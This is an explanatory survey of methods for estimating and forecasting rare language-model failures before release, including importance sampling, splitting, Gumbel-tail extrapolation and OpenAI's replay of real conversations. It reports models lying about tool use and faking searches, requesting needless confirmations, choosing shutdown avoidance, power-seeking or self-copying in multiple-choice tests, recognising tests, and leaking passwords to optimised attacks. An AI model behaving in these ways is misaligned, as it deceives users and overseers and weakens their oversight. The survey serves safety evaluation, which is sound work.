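The method is fast enough to test how much a prompt's wording matters. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without changing their meaning. Some rewordings raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewording. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the high-risk rewordings produce harmful answers quickly. Nobody has checked the one-in-eight-million figure, because 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to measure probabilities far below 1 in 10,000.

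A single prompt's risk therefore doesn't predict well what happens after release, but the risks of many prompts together can support a forecast. Angell and colleagues put 30% of the reworded prompts in a test set and treated the rest as prompts the model would meet later. If F is the share of test prompts whose elicitation probability is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 - F^n. With F at 99%, for example, 100 new prompts have a 63% chance of including one above the threshold. The forecasts matched the held-out prompts well, but this was probably an easy test. The prompts seem to have been split by rewording, so nearly every "new" prompt would have been another version of a request in the test set. The formula also can't forecast risks above the highest one in the test set, which requires extreme value theory.

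Dorman and colleagues use importance sampling without building a separate model. They start with one complete text, cut it at a random point and have the original model rewrite the rest. They then keep or reject the new version using a rule that favours extreme texts. Many repetitions give a sample that overrepresents rare outcomes, and reweighting corrects for this. They tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, with one main prompt about a rhinoceros in a forest. The rare event was a story that scored as very hard to read on a standard index based on word and sentence length.

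Each method used about 420 million tokens, but the tilted samples reached outcomes orders of magnitude rarer than 4.2 million ordinary stories could show. They also showed that the hardest stories to read were often highly repetitive. One broke down into repeating the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The model gave such texts a high probability even though no person would write them. A filter that counts repeated tokens could catch many of them with little compute.

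These estimates are rough for the rarest events. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their runs, some changed by nearly 100%, so they are probably right only to the order of magnitude. Yang and colleagues later tried the method on events of known probability. It was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of any event rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

Yang and colleagues' own method, iterative unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. The penalty gets stronger when the weights become too uneven. To build their variants, Angell and colleagues need examples of the failure, which are hard to get if the failure is very rare. Iterative unalignment instead trains towards a stand-in for the failure, such as a high probability for a particular word. The stand-in may also cover harmless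 texts, which only wastes samples. If it leaves out some ways of failing, the estimate has the same problem as in the overwritten file example.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular word in the next 10 to 50 tokens. Such events are very different from harmful actions, but their probabilities can be checked accurately. Adding up the probabilities the model gives the word at each step, until it first appears, yields an estimate from every ordinary run, even if the word never appears. The researchers could therefore verify probabilities as low as one in a billion to within about 1%.

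Some words had between a one in 100 million and a one in 10 million chance of appearing in 50 tokens from GPT-2 Small. For these words, about 1,100 samples from the variant put 95% of the estimates within a factor of ten of the truth, while ordinary sampling required about 92 million. Including the training of the variant, the saving was about 950-fold.

The method saved less computation on more complicated events. When three words had to appear in any order, the variant had to cover all six orderings, and the method reduced computation by a factor of about 11 at best, including training. For the most common of these combinations, which appears about once in 150 runs, it took 146 times as much computation as counting. Gains were also generally smaller on the larger model. Both results matter for agents, which use much larger models and can usually fail in more than six ways.

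### Splitting

Splitting, a different approach, turns one tiny probability into a product of larger ones. It needs a score s that rises as a run gets closer to failure, and a series of levels L1, L2 and so on, up to the level LK that counts as a failure. Then

P(failure) = P(s ≥ L1) × P(s ≥ L2, given s ≥ L1) × ... × P(s ≥ LK, given s ≥ LK-1).

For example, if a run has a one-in-ten chance of passing each of nine levels in turn, the probability of failure is one in a billion. Testers start with 1,000 ordinary runs and measure the share that reaches the first level. They discard the runs that fall short, copy the rest until there are 1,000 again, vary the copies, and repeat the process for the next level. If the runs at each level were independent, 9,000 runs would estimate the one-in-a-billion chance with a standard error of about 28%. Counting failures in ordinary runs would take about 12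 billion runs to reach the same precision.

The savings depend on a good score for how close a run is to failure. Recording only whether an agent deleted important data doesn't show how close a successful run came to doing so. Yang and colleagues point out that the perfect score would be the chance of eventual failure from each point in the run. Before the first token, however, that chance is the probability the testers want to measure, and training a model to predict it would take many examples of the failure.

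*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) borrows a related method from molecular simulation. The original model writes all the text, and the method only changes how much computation each partly written answer gets. Suppose a model has begun 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and at a checkpoint two seem to be heading towards failure. The method copies these two at random until there are 50, each with a weight of 0.0004, and replaces the other 98 with 50 random draws from them, each with a weight of 0.0196. The model then continues all 100. After several checkpoints, the estimated probability of failure is the total weight of the answers that end in failure.

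The total weight of each group stays the same at every checkpoint, so the estimate is right on average however the testers group the answers, though poor grouping makes it less precise. Liu and colleagues grouped the early text by the model's internal numbers, then switched to a toxicity score once there was enough text for the score to be meaningful.

Their main comparison used a story prompt that had led TinyStories-33M to write a toxic story 13 times in about a million ordinary samples. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the best version of the method gave an average within 1% of that rate. That agreement is mostly luck, since 13 occurrences determine the rate only to within about 28%, and the 40 runs varied widely. The spread between runs is a fairer measure. It was about 2.1 × 10^-5 for that version and would be about 2.9 × 10^-5 for ordinary sampling, so the method needed about half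 as many samples for the same precision. Angell and colleagues' method had a spread of 3.7 × 10^-5 on the same task, which is worse than ordinary sampling.

Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after collecting their samples, which made the event about 6.6 times as common. Estimates from reweighted variant samples were then about 60% too low, because the variants targeted the old definition and rarely produced the newly included stories. Most versions of the weighted ensemble were still within 2%.

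### Estimates from a model's internal activations

All the methods above have to produce at least one failure to give an estimate above zero. Wu and Hilton wanted a method that works even when nobody can find a failure. They studied how often a random prompt makes a particular token the most likely next one, using three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight sources of prompts, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or unrelated English words. They found the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion prompts per source, and selected tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then had only 65,536 runs.

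Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling that search for prompts that raise the chosen token's score. The others extrapolate from the model's activations, the internal numbers it calculates before giving an answer. The more successful of these uses the final list of activations, from which the model calculates every token's score. It splits each prompt's list into two parts that are uncorrelated across prompts, then combines every prompt's first part with every prompt's second part. This turns 65,536 real lists into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these in which the chosen token scores highest.

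This works only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Suppose the token ranks first only when both parts take unusual values, and each part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. The probability that the token ranks first is then 1 in 100 million if the parts are independent, but 1 in 10,000 if they always become unusual together.

Importance sampling did better overall than the activation-based approach in Wu and Hilton's comparison, and both beat ordinary sampling. Importance sampling finds failing prompts, which developers already train models on. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activations because an estimate that doesn't need a failing prompt might let developers reduce failures that no search can find.

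*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to a model's activations instead of its prompts, moving them within a probability distribution fitted to real examples. It measures progress by the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score of any other token, and each level narrows that gap. Unlike Wu and Hilton's method, it doesn't mix parts of different examples, but the fitted distribution still treats the activations as independent after a rescaling that removes their correlations. The distribution must also hold far from the examples, and the method can reach activations that no actual text would produce. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not guarantees.

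### The costs of guessing too high and too low

Overestimating a failure rate can delay a useful product or send engineers after a minor fault, while underestimating it can lead a company to release a system that harms people. Anyone comparing estimation methods has to decide how much each kind of error matters, and that decision can change which method ranks best.

The table gives the penalty for several errors under four scoring rules. Squared relative error is the square of (estimate/truth - 1). Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which is r - ln r - 1, where r is the truth divided by the estimate. Yang and colleagues count how many orders of magnitude the estimate is off by. Parulekar and Liu designed an adjustable rule, shown here at its balanced setting.

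| Estimate | Squared relative error | Itakura–Saito | Orders of magnitude | Parulekar and Liu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times too high | 9,801 | 3.6 | 2 | 16.2 |
| 10 times too high | 81 | 1.4 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 10 times too low | 0.81 | 6.7 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 100 times too low | 0.98 | 94 | 2 | 16.2 |
| Zero | 1 | Infinite | Infinite | Large but finite |

Squared relative error is dangerous for safety work because a method that always answers "zero" gets an error of 1, far lower than that of a method whose estimates are ten times too high. The Itakura–Saito loss instead penalizes underestimates more heavily, and its penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite. This was a problem in practice because importance sampling often found no failing prompts and so returned zero. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities,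 which someone measuring an unknown risk couldn't do.

Parulekar and Liu found that without the adjustment, importance sampling estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest tokens. Of the two activation methods, splitting did better under the balanced rule on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one. Wu and Hilton's recombination method did better when the rule penalized low estimates much more than high ones, because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. A regulator deciding whether to allow a dangerous system might reasonably prefer that bias, but a team deciding which of 50 faults to fix first would do better with the method whose errors are balanced.

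### How far these tests are from a deployed agent

None of these studies measured an agent's failures.

| Study | Models | What counted as the event | Check on the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | One to four layers | One particular next token | 4.3 billion ordinary runs, or about four sightings of the rarest events |
| Angell and colleagues | Five open chat models | Harmful, flattering or invented answers | 10,000 ordinary answers per prompt |
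| Dorman and colleagues | TinyStories-8M | Hard-to-read or improbable stories | 4.2 million ordinary stories |
| Liu and colleagues | TinyStories-33M, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Toxic stories, harmful answers | About a million stories, or 10,000 answers |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 | Chosen words, profanity | Token probabilities or counts from ordinary runs |

The studies could check realistic failures only when those failures were fairly common, and the very rare events they checked were artificial. In Liu and colleagues' published comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the harmful answers had probabilities of 0.25% to 3.8%, which a few thousand ordinary samples can measure.

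In principle, importance sampling extends to an agent's whole task. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations of several turns, in which the weight is the product of the ratios for everything the model wrote. User replies and tool results don't enter the weight, because they are equally likely whichever model they respond to. But an agent may write tens of thousands of tokens in one task, compared with 100 or fewer in the experiments on stories and words, and each token can make the weights more uneven. One remedy is to use the variant for only a few tokens and the original for the rest, which then have a ratio of exactly 1. Angell and colleagues do this within a single answer. To do it for an agent, testers would have to know at which step to use the variant.

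Most of these methods also need the model's weights or its token probabilities, which companies rarely share for their best models. Dorman and colleagues' method, in its basic form, needs only the completions. They calculated that making a histogram like theirs for Gemini would use about a second of Google's worldwide processing, though this estimate covers only one prompt and 100 tokens of output.

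Testers also can't use a customer's computer to run a variant that deletes data half the time. They have to run it in a sealed copy of the environment, so they estimate how often the original agent would fail in that copy, which may not match the real system.

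## Can a small test forecast failures in a much larger deployment?

A team that tests 1,000 prompts and then releases a model to answer a billion needs to know about prompts it hasn't tested. Counting failures doesn't help much, because a test of 1,000 prompts with no failures only shows that the failure probability is probably below about 1 in 330. Angell and colleagues' formula for forecasting from measured prompts can't predict any risk above the highest one in the test set. Since 2025, researchers have tried two other approaches, extrapolating from the prompts that came closest to causing a failure and replaying real conversations with the new model before its release.

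### Why the worst prompts matter most

If a test samples one answer per prompt, a prompt that causes a failure in 3 of every 10,000 answers will almost certainly pass, and so will one that causes a failure in one of every trillion. Measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the failure, shows the difference between them even when no failure has occurred.

The probability of failure often varies by many orders of magnitude between prompts, so a few prompts account for most of the expected failures. Suppose 999 prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure and one prompt has a 10% chance. If users send each prompt once, the expected number of failures is 0.101, and 99% of that comes from the one bad prompt. The risk of a deployment therefore depends mainly on how likely its worst prompts are to cause a failure, and a larger deployment will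 usually include worse ones. The exception is a model that has the same small chance of failing on every prompt.

### Extending a line from the ten worst prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this idea to predict the worst prompt in a deployment from a much smaller test. Its "Gumbel-tail method" has five steps.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt. The test prompts must come from the same source as the deployment prompts.
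2. Convert each p into a score, -ln(-ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all prompts would score at least as high as each one. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the shares are 1/1,001 for the highest score, 2/1,001 for the second and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = a × score + b, to these ten points.
5. To forecast the worst of n prompts, find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n, which is -(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back into a probability.

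The two logarithms in the score keep every predicted probability between 0 and 1, however high the score. A line drawn through ln p would eventually predict probabilities above 1.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem does for maxima what the central limit theorem does for averages. If the highest of many independent draws settles into a fixed shape after rescaling, that shape belongs to one of three families. One is the Gumbel family, in which the chance of exceeding x is

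1 - exp(-e^(-(x - μ)/β)),

where μ sets the location and β the spread. When x is large, the inner term e^(-(x - μ)/β) is tiny, and 1 - e^(-ε) is almost equal to ε for any tiny ε. The chance is therefore about e^(-(x - μ)/β), and its logarithm falls in a straight line as x rises.

Jones and colleagues use an analogy to suggest that a language model's scores belong to the Gumbel family, because the theorem doesn't show this. During training, the logarithm of a model's error tends to fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the computation rises, and they reason that searching through more prompts for the worst one resembles adding more training. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but evidence that it works has to come from tests.

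### A worked example

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts makes a model fail once in a million answers, and the worst of 1,000 makes it fail once in 10,000. For simplicity, the line in this example goes through these two points instead of the ten highest scores. The first two rows of the table are measurements and the rest are forecasts.

| Number of prompts | -ln p for the worst prompt | Score | Chance that the worst prompt fails |
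|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | -2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | -2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | -1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | -1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 2.7 | -1.00 | 6.5% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.405 to the score, which multiplies -ln p by two thirds. Fitting a straight line to ln p instead would have predicted a 1% chance of failure for the worst of 10,000 prompts and certain failure for the worst of 100,000.

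The same line gives two other forecasts that Jones and colleagues define. The first is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. In the example, about one prompt in 2.6 million would fail more than 10% of the time. The second is the chance of at least one failure when users send each prompt once. If the probabilities follow the line exactly, this chance is about 10% for 100,000 prompts, even though the worst prompt fails only 1.7% of the time. The worst ten prompts account for just over half of the expected failures, and the worst 100 account for about 90%.

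Small changes in the measurements can change the forecast a lot. If the worst of the 1,000 prompts failed once in 30,000 answers instead of once in 10,000, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%. If it failed once in 3,000, the forecast would rise to 6.8%. The worst prompt's failure rate could easily vary that much from one random test to another.

### How accurate the forecasts were

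Jones and colleagues first tested forecasts of misuse. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts seeking information about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The team then measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each were to reply with one specified sentence containing the information. They could compute this probability from the model's token probabilities, so they could check forecasts against the prompt most likely to produce the sentence in sets of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

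In forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. The paper also gives 72% for its wider range of test and deployment sizes. It compares its method with a log-normal model, which assumes that all the test prompts' scores follow a bell curve. Most prompts are far from causing a failure, so the curve's shape depends mainly on prompts that hardly matter to the forecast. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

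| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: failure chance of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts above 50% | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. If 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses would not matter in practice, because some of the specified sentences had probabilities far below one in a billion, and a failure with a chance of 10^-20 is no more of a concern than one with a chance of 10^-24. The average absolute error was below 0.02.

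Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst prompt's risk in 34% of the misuse forecasts, and the log-normal model did so in 72%. An unbiased method would do so about half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate risk. Increasing the test from 100 prompts to 1,000 cut the Gumbel-tail method's average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude but barely changed the log-normal model's.

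A model can give the same information without using the specified sentence, so the team also sampled at least 100 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. In cases where no test prompt produced the term in more than half its answers but some deployment prompt did, the method correctly forecast this 75% of the time. This version is closer to what an operator needs, but it takes far more computation, and 100 samples per prompt can't measure probabilities much below 1%. Importance sampling could reduce the computation needed.

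The misaligned choices came from 107 multiple-choice questions, each with one option in which the model sought power, avoided being shut down or copied itself elsewhere. The team generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose the bad option under each one. The forecast probability for the worst system prompt was off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal model. The forecast was too low about 24% of the time, compared with about 90% for the log-normal model.

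These averages overstate the method's advantage because they include questions on which some test prompt already made the model prefer the bad option. The advantage was smaller on the remaining questions, where the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. The two methods did about equally well when the team averaged the model's answers over random sets of ten questions. Jones and colleagues also warn that a model's multiple-choice answers might not match what it does in open-ended situations.

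A forecast can be useful for comparing options even when its exact figure is wrong. The team asked whether someone searching for a bad prompt should generate many with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. The forecasts were right about which option was better 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common answer. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

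These deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of prompts too, since that requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is six factors of ten, twice as many as in their longest forecasts. They also found that the overestimates grew as they extrapolated further.

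### Why forecasts are usually too high and sometimes far too low

Anthropic's summary of this work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature further down. The method may fail if the pattern changes beyond the range tested, just as shallow measurements would miss the layer in many lakes where the temperature suddenly drops.

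*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates the forecast error into parts with different causes. One part is noise that affects every model in the same way and usually makes the forecast too high. The method assumes that 1 prompt in 1,001 would reach the highest of 1,000 scores. The true share varies from test to test, and averaging its logarithm gives a typical value of about 1 in 1,780. The error shrinks quickly for lower scores.

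| Rank among 1,000 test prompts | Rarity the method assumes | Typical true rarity |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 1,780 |
| Second | 1 in 500 | 1 in 656 |
| Tenth | 1 in 100 | 1 in 105 |

The method assigns the top scores too narrow a range of rarities, so it overestimates how fast scores rise with rarity, and the extended line is too high on average. Assuming different rarities can remove this bias, but the line still varies randomly from test to test, even if the true tail is perfectly straight.

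Schwarzer and Niekum reject treating the bias as a safety margin, because its size depends on how many points the line uses, how much larger the deployment is and the shape of the tail. They suggest making an accurate forecast and then adding a deliberate margin.

Curvature also causes part of the error. The forecast is too high if the scores rise more slowly than a straight line, and too low if they rise faster. Even the bell curve, whose maximum tends towards the Gumbel shape, has a slightly curved tail at any practical test size.

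The most dangerous error occurs when the deployment contains a rare group of bad prompts that the test misses. Suppose the model in the worked example fails half the time on prompts that use a particular trick, and one prompt in 20,000 uses it. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of including none of them, in which case its results would give no sign of the problem. The line would still predict that the worst of 100,000 prompts fails 1.7% of the time, but the deployment would contain about five prompts that fail 50% of the time.

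This kind of error seems to occur with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used a test of 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 prompts. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment was only about eight times larger than the test.

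Jones and colleagues' forecasts were mostly too high, perhaps because their prompts were more alike than those of real users, who write about many unrelated things. For each substance, one model wrote all 100,000 prompts from the same instructions.

### Training a model to be easier to forecast

If a model's behaviour on common prompts is a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting formula can fix the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test and a large simulated deployment, forecast the worst deployment scores from the test, and adjust the model to reduce the forecasting error.

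A model could also become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one trial without a safeguard against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the model's highest chance of leaking a secret rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment meant to raise a prompt's risk score.

They tested this version on a small language model instructed never to reveal a password. Most of the prompts were moderately effective attempts to get the password, and about one in 300 was an attack that a computer search had optimised against the model. The test sets held 44 prompts and usually contained no optimised attack, while the simulated deployments of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. The new training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the error itself fell by a factor of nearly eight. Ordinary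 safety training and a correction applied to the forecast afterwards each cut the squared error by a factor of less than six. Both the new training and ordinary safety training made the worst leak about 40 orders of magnitude less likely.

Schwarzer and Niekum's method cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14 in a simple game where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on traps. Ordinary training, which only taught the agent to play better, did about as well, with a factor of 15. When they also corrected the forecasts afterwards, the factors rose to 52 for their method and 26 for ordinary training.

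The gains on real prompts were smaller. In early runs on the toxic WildChat messages, both the new method and ordinary safety training ruined the models' replies. A gentler version kept the replies normal, improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts, and cut total squared error by a factor of 3.2.

The largest model had eight billion parameters. In the language-model experiments, the training score depended only on the first token of the reply. Training against such a score could teach a model to misbehave later in the reply instead. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a model in the password experiment. The model leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none after.

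The method also needs risk scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts during training, so it saves work only if a team later makes many forecasts from small tests. It hasn't solved the problem of the missing group, either. The experiments used new prompts of the same kinds as the training prompts, so they don't show that training helps with a trick nobody thought to include.

### Replaying real conversations

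OpenAI has tried to make the test more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a replacement. Other models then graded the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use or writing sexual content that the company forbids. The researchers used the share of replies with each problem as a forecast of its rate after release. Unlike the Gumbel-tail method, this method doesn't extrapolate, so a failure affects the forecast only if it appears in the sample.

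OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecast failure rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with the rates in real conversations, graded the same way after each release. The comparison covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with personal identifiers removed, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. Because the same graders marked the forecasts and the real conversations, the error measures how well the method predicts the graders' results. If the graders missed a fifth of the failures both times, we couldn't tell from the comparison.

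Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made before the researchers saw the outcomes. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before any of them looked at the results. They later corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures, both of which had made their method look better than it was.

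The table shows some of the more and less accurate GPT-5.4 forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search.

| Misbehaviour | Rate for previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
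| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of calculator hacking was forecast to fall but tripled, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Across all 20 categories, 12 forecasts were too low and seven were too high.

Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score on the registered measure was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate had changed less. An operator therefore has more reason to use the simulation to predict what a new model will change than to get a rough rate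 for familiar problems.

The team also compared the simulation with a standard OpenAI safety test built from prompts that had caused trouble before. For categories that both methods covered and whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. The standard test was right in 7 of 13, about what guessing would achieve.

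One advantage of replayed conversations is that models rarely recognise them as tests, since recognising a test could change how a model behaves. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations, it labelled about 5% of both the real and the simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of traditional tests.

Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the live service, not from changes in what users asked. When the researchers removed the effect of those differences, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. Such differences are harder to avoid for agents, because an agent's next step depends on files, websites and programs that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

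For coding agents, the team had another model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time and examples of past responses. A judge model then tried to pick the real run from a pair containing one real and one simulated run. It wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these materials and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

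OpenAI now uses such simulations in its releases. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that simulations produced many of the observations of misbehaviour in that model's safety report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which the new model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is a forecast, and it needs the same check against later use as the GPT-5.4 forecasts.

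Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, but they can replay public ones. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. That is accurate enough to separate common problems from uncommon ones, at least for OpenAI's chat models.

Neither source of conversations helps much with very rare failures. OpenAI says its implementation of the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing risky conversations more often and correcting for the difference, as in importance sampling. This would still miss failures that depend on abilities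 the old model lacked, if the old conversations never require those abilities. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend separate tests for rare and severe failures.

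## Do small errors add up to certain failure on long tasks?

The forecasts so far were for single prompts and replies, but an agent's task may take thousands of steps. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right and one mistake ruins the task, an agent completes a 1,000-step task with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For 10,000 steps the chance is about 0.005%. People often conclude from this compounding-error argument that no system with a small error rate can do long tasks.

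The arithmetic is correct, but whether it describes a real agent depends on three assumptions that Miranda (2026) sets out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired.

The assumption that every step has the same error rate matters least. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 steps never go wrong and the other ten each go wrong 10% of the time. The average error rate is still 0.1% per step, and the chance of a flawless run is 35%, compared with 37% when the rate is constant.

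The independence assumption matters more, and dropping it often raises the chance of a flawless run. Suppose an agent misreads the task in half of its runs and errs on 0.2% of steps in those runs, but never errs in the other half. The average error rate is again 0.1%, but 57% of runs are flawless because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs.

The third assumption matters most. If an agent can find and repair its mistakes, its chance of success is not the chance that it never makes one.

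### LeCun's argument against language models

The best-known version of the argument comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who made it in a 2022 paper and in talks and posts around 2023. If each new token has a chance e of making the answer unacceptable, an answer of n tokens is acceptable with probability (1 - e)^n. With e at 1%, half of all answers are unacceptable after about 70 tokens, and with e at 0.1%, after about 700. Halving the error rate only doubles the length a model can manage. In posts from the time, which the Japanese-language page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun accepted that training can reduce e but wrote that it cannot eliminate the problem.

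*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, an online post, quotes a supporter's explanation of why errors should accumulate. A language model learns to continue text that people wrote. If it writes about a chess game and mistakenly says the queen has been captured, it then has to continue a text that no chess book would contain, and its next moves make even less sense. This explanation is more pessimistic than the formula, because each error makes the next one more likely.

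The shortest reply in that discussion was that "inner monologue works." A model that writes out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it, so the chance of a wrong final answer can fall as the text gets longer. LeCun's supporter then defended a different claim, that a model's texts become exponentially less likely as examples of human writing as they get longer. That follows whenever the model differs consistently from human writers, but as the first section showed, an unlikely text can still be correct.

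Someone in the discussion also had GPT-4 play chess against a strong program. It lasted much longer than the previous model had, but about 30 moves in it lost track of the position and suggested three illegal moves. The result fits LeCun's prediction that a better model still fails, but later. A few lines of code checking each move against the real board would have caught all three.

LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). But PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated his conclusion in September 2025. Since then, models that write one token at a time have completed tasks that take skilled people more than a working day. If such a task takes a million tokens and the model succeeds half the time, LeCun's formula requires an e of about seven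 in ten million. It is more plausible that models make mistakes far more often than that and repair most of them.

### A half-life for AI agents

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has collected the most useful data on how success rates fall as tasks get longer. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it an even chance. An agent with a one-hour horizon can do half of the tasks that take an expert an hour, although it may finish them in minutes.

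Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a very simple model fitted METR's first results about as well as METR's own curve. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon, T50, as its half-life. The chance of success on a task of length t is

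S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T50).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work half the time can't simply do it twice to produce two days' work, because it would get through both days only a quarter of the time. The horizon for any other success rate p also follows from the half-life:

T_p = T50 × ln(p)/ln(0.5).

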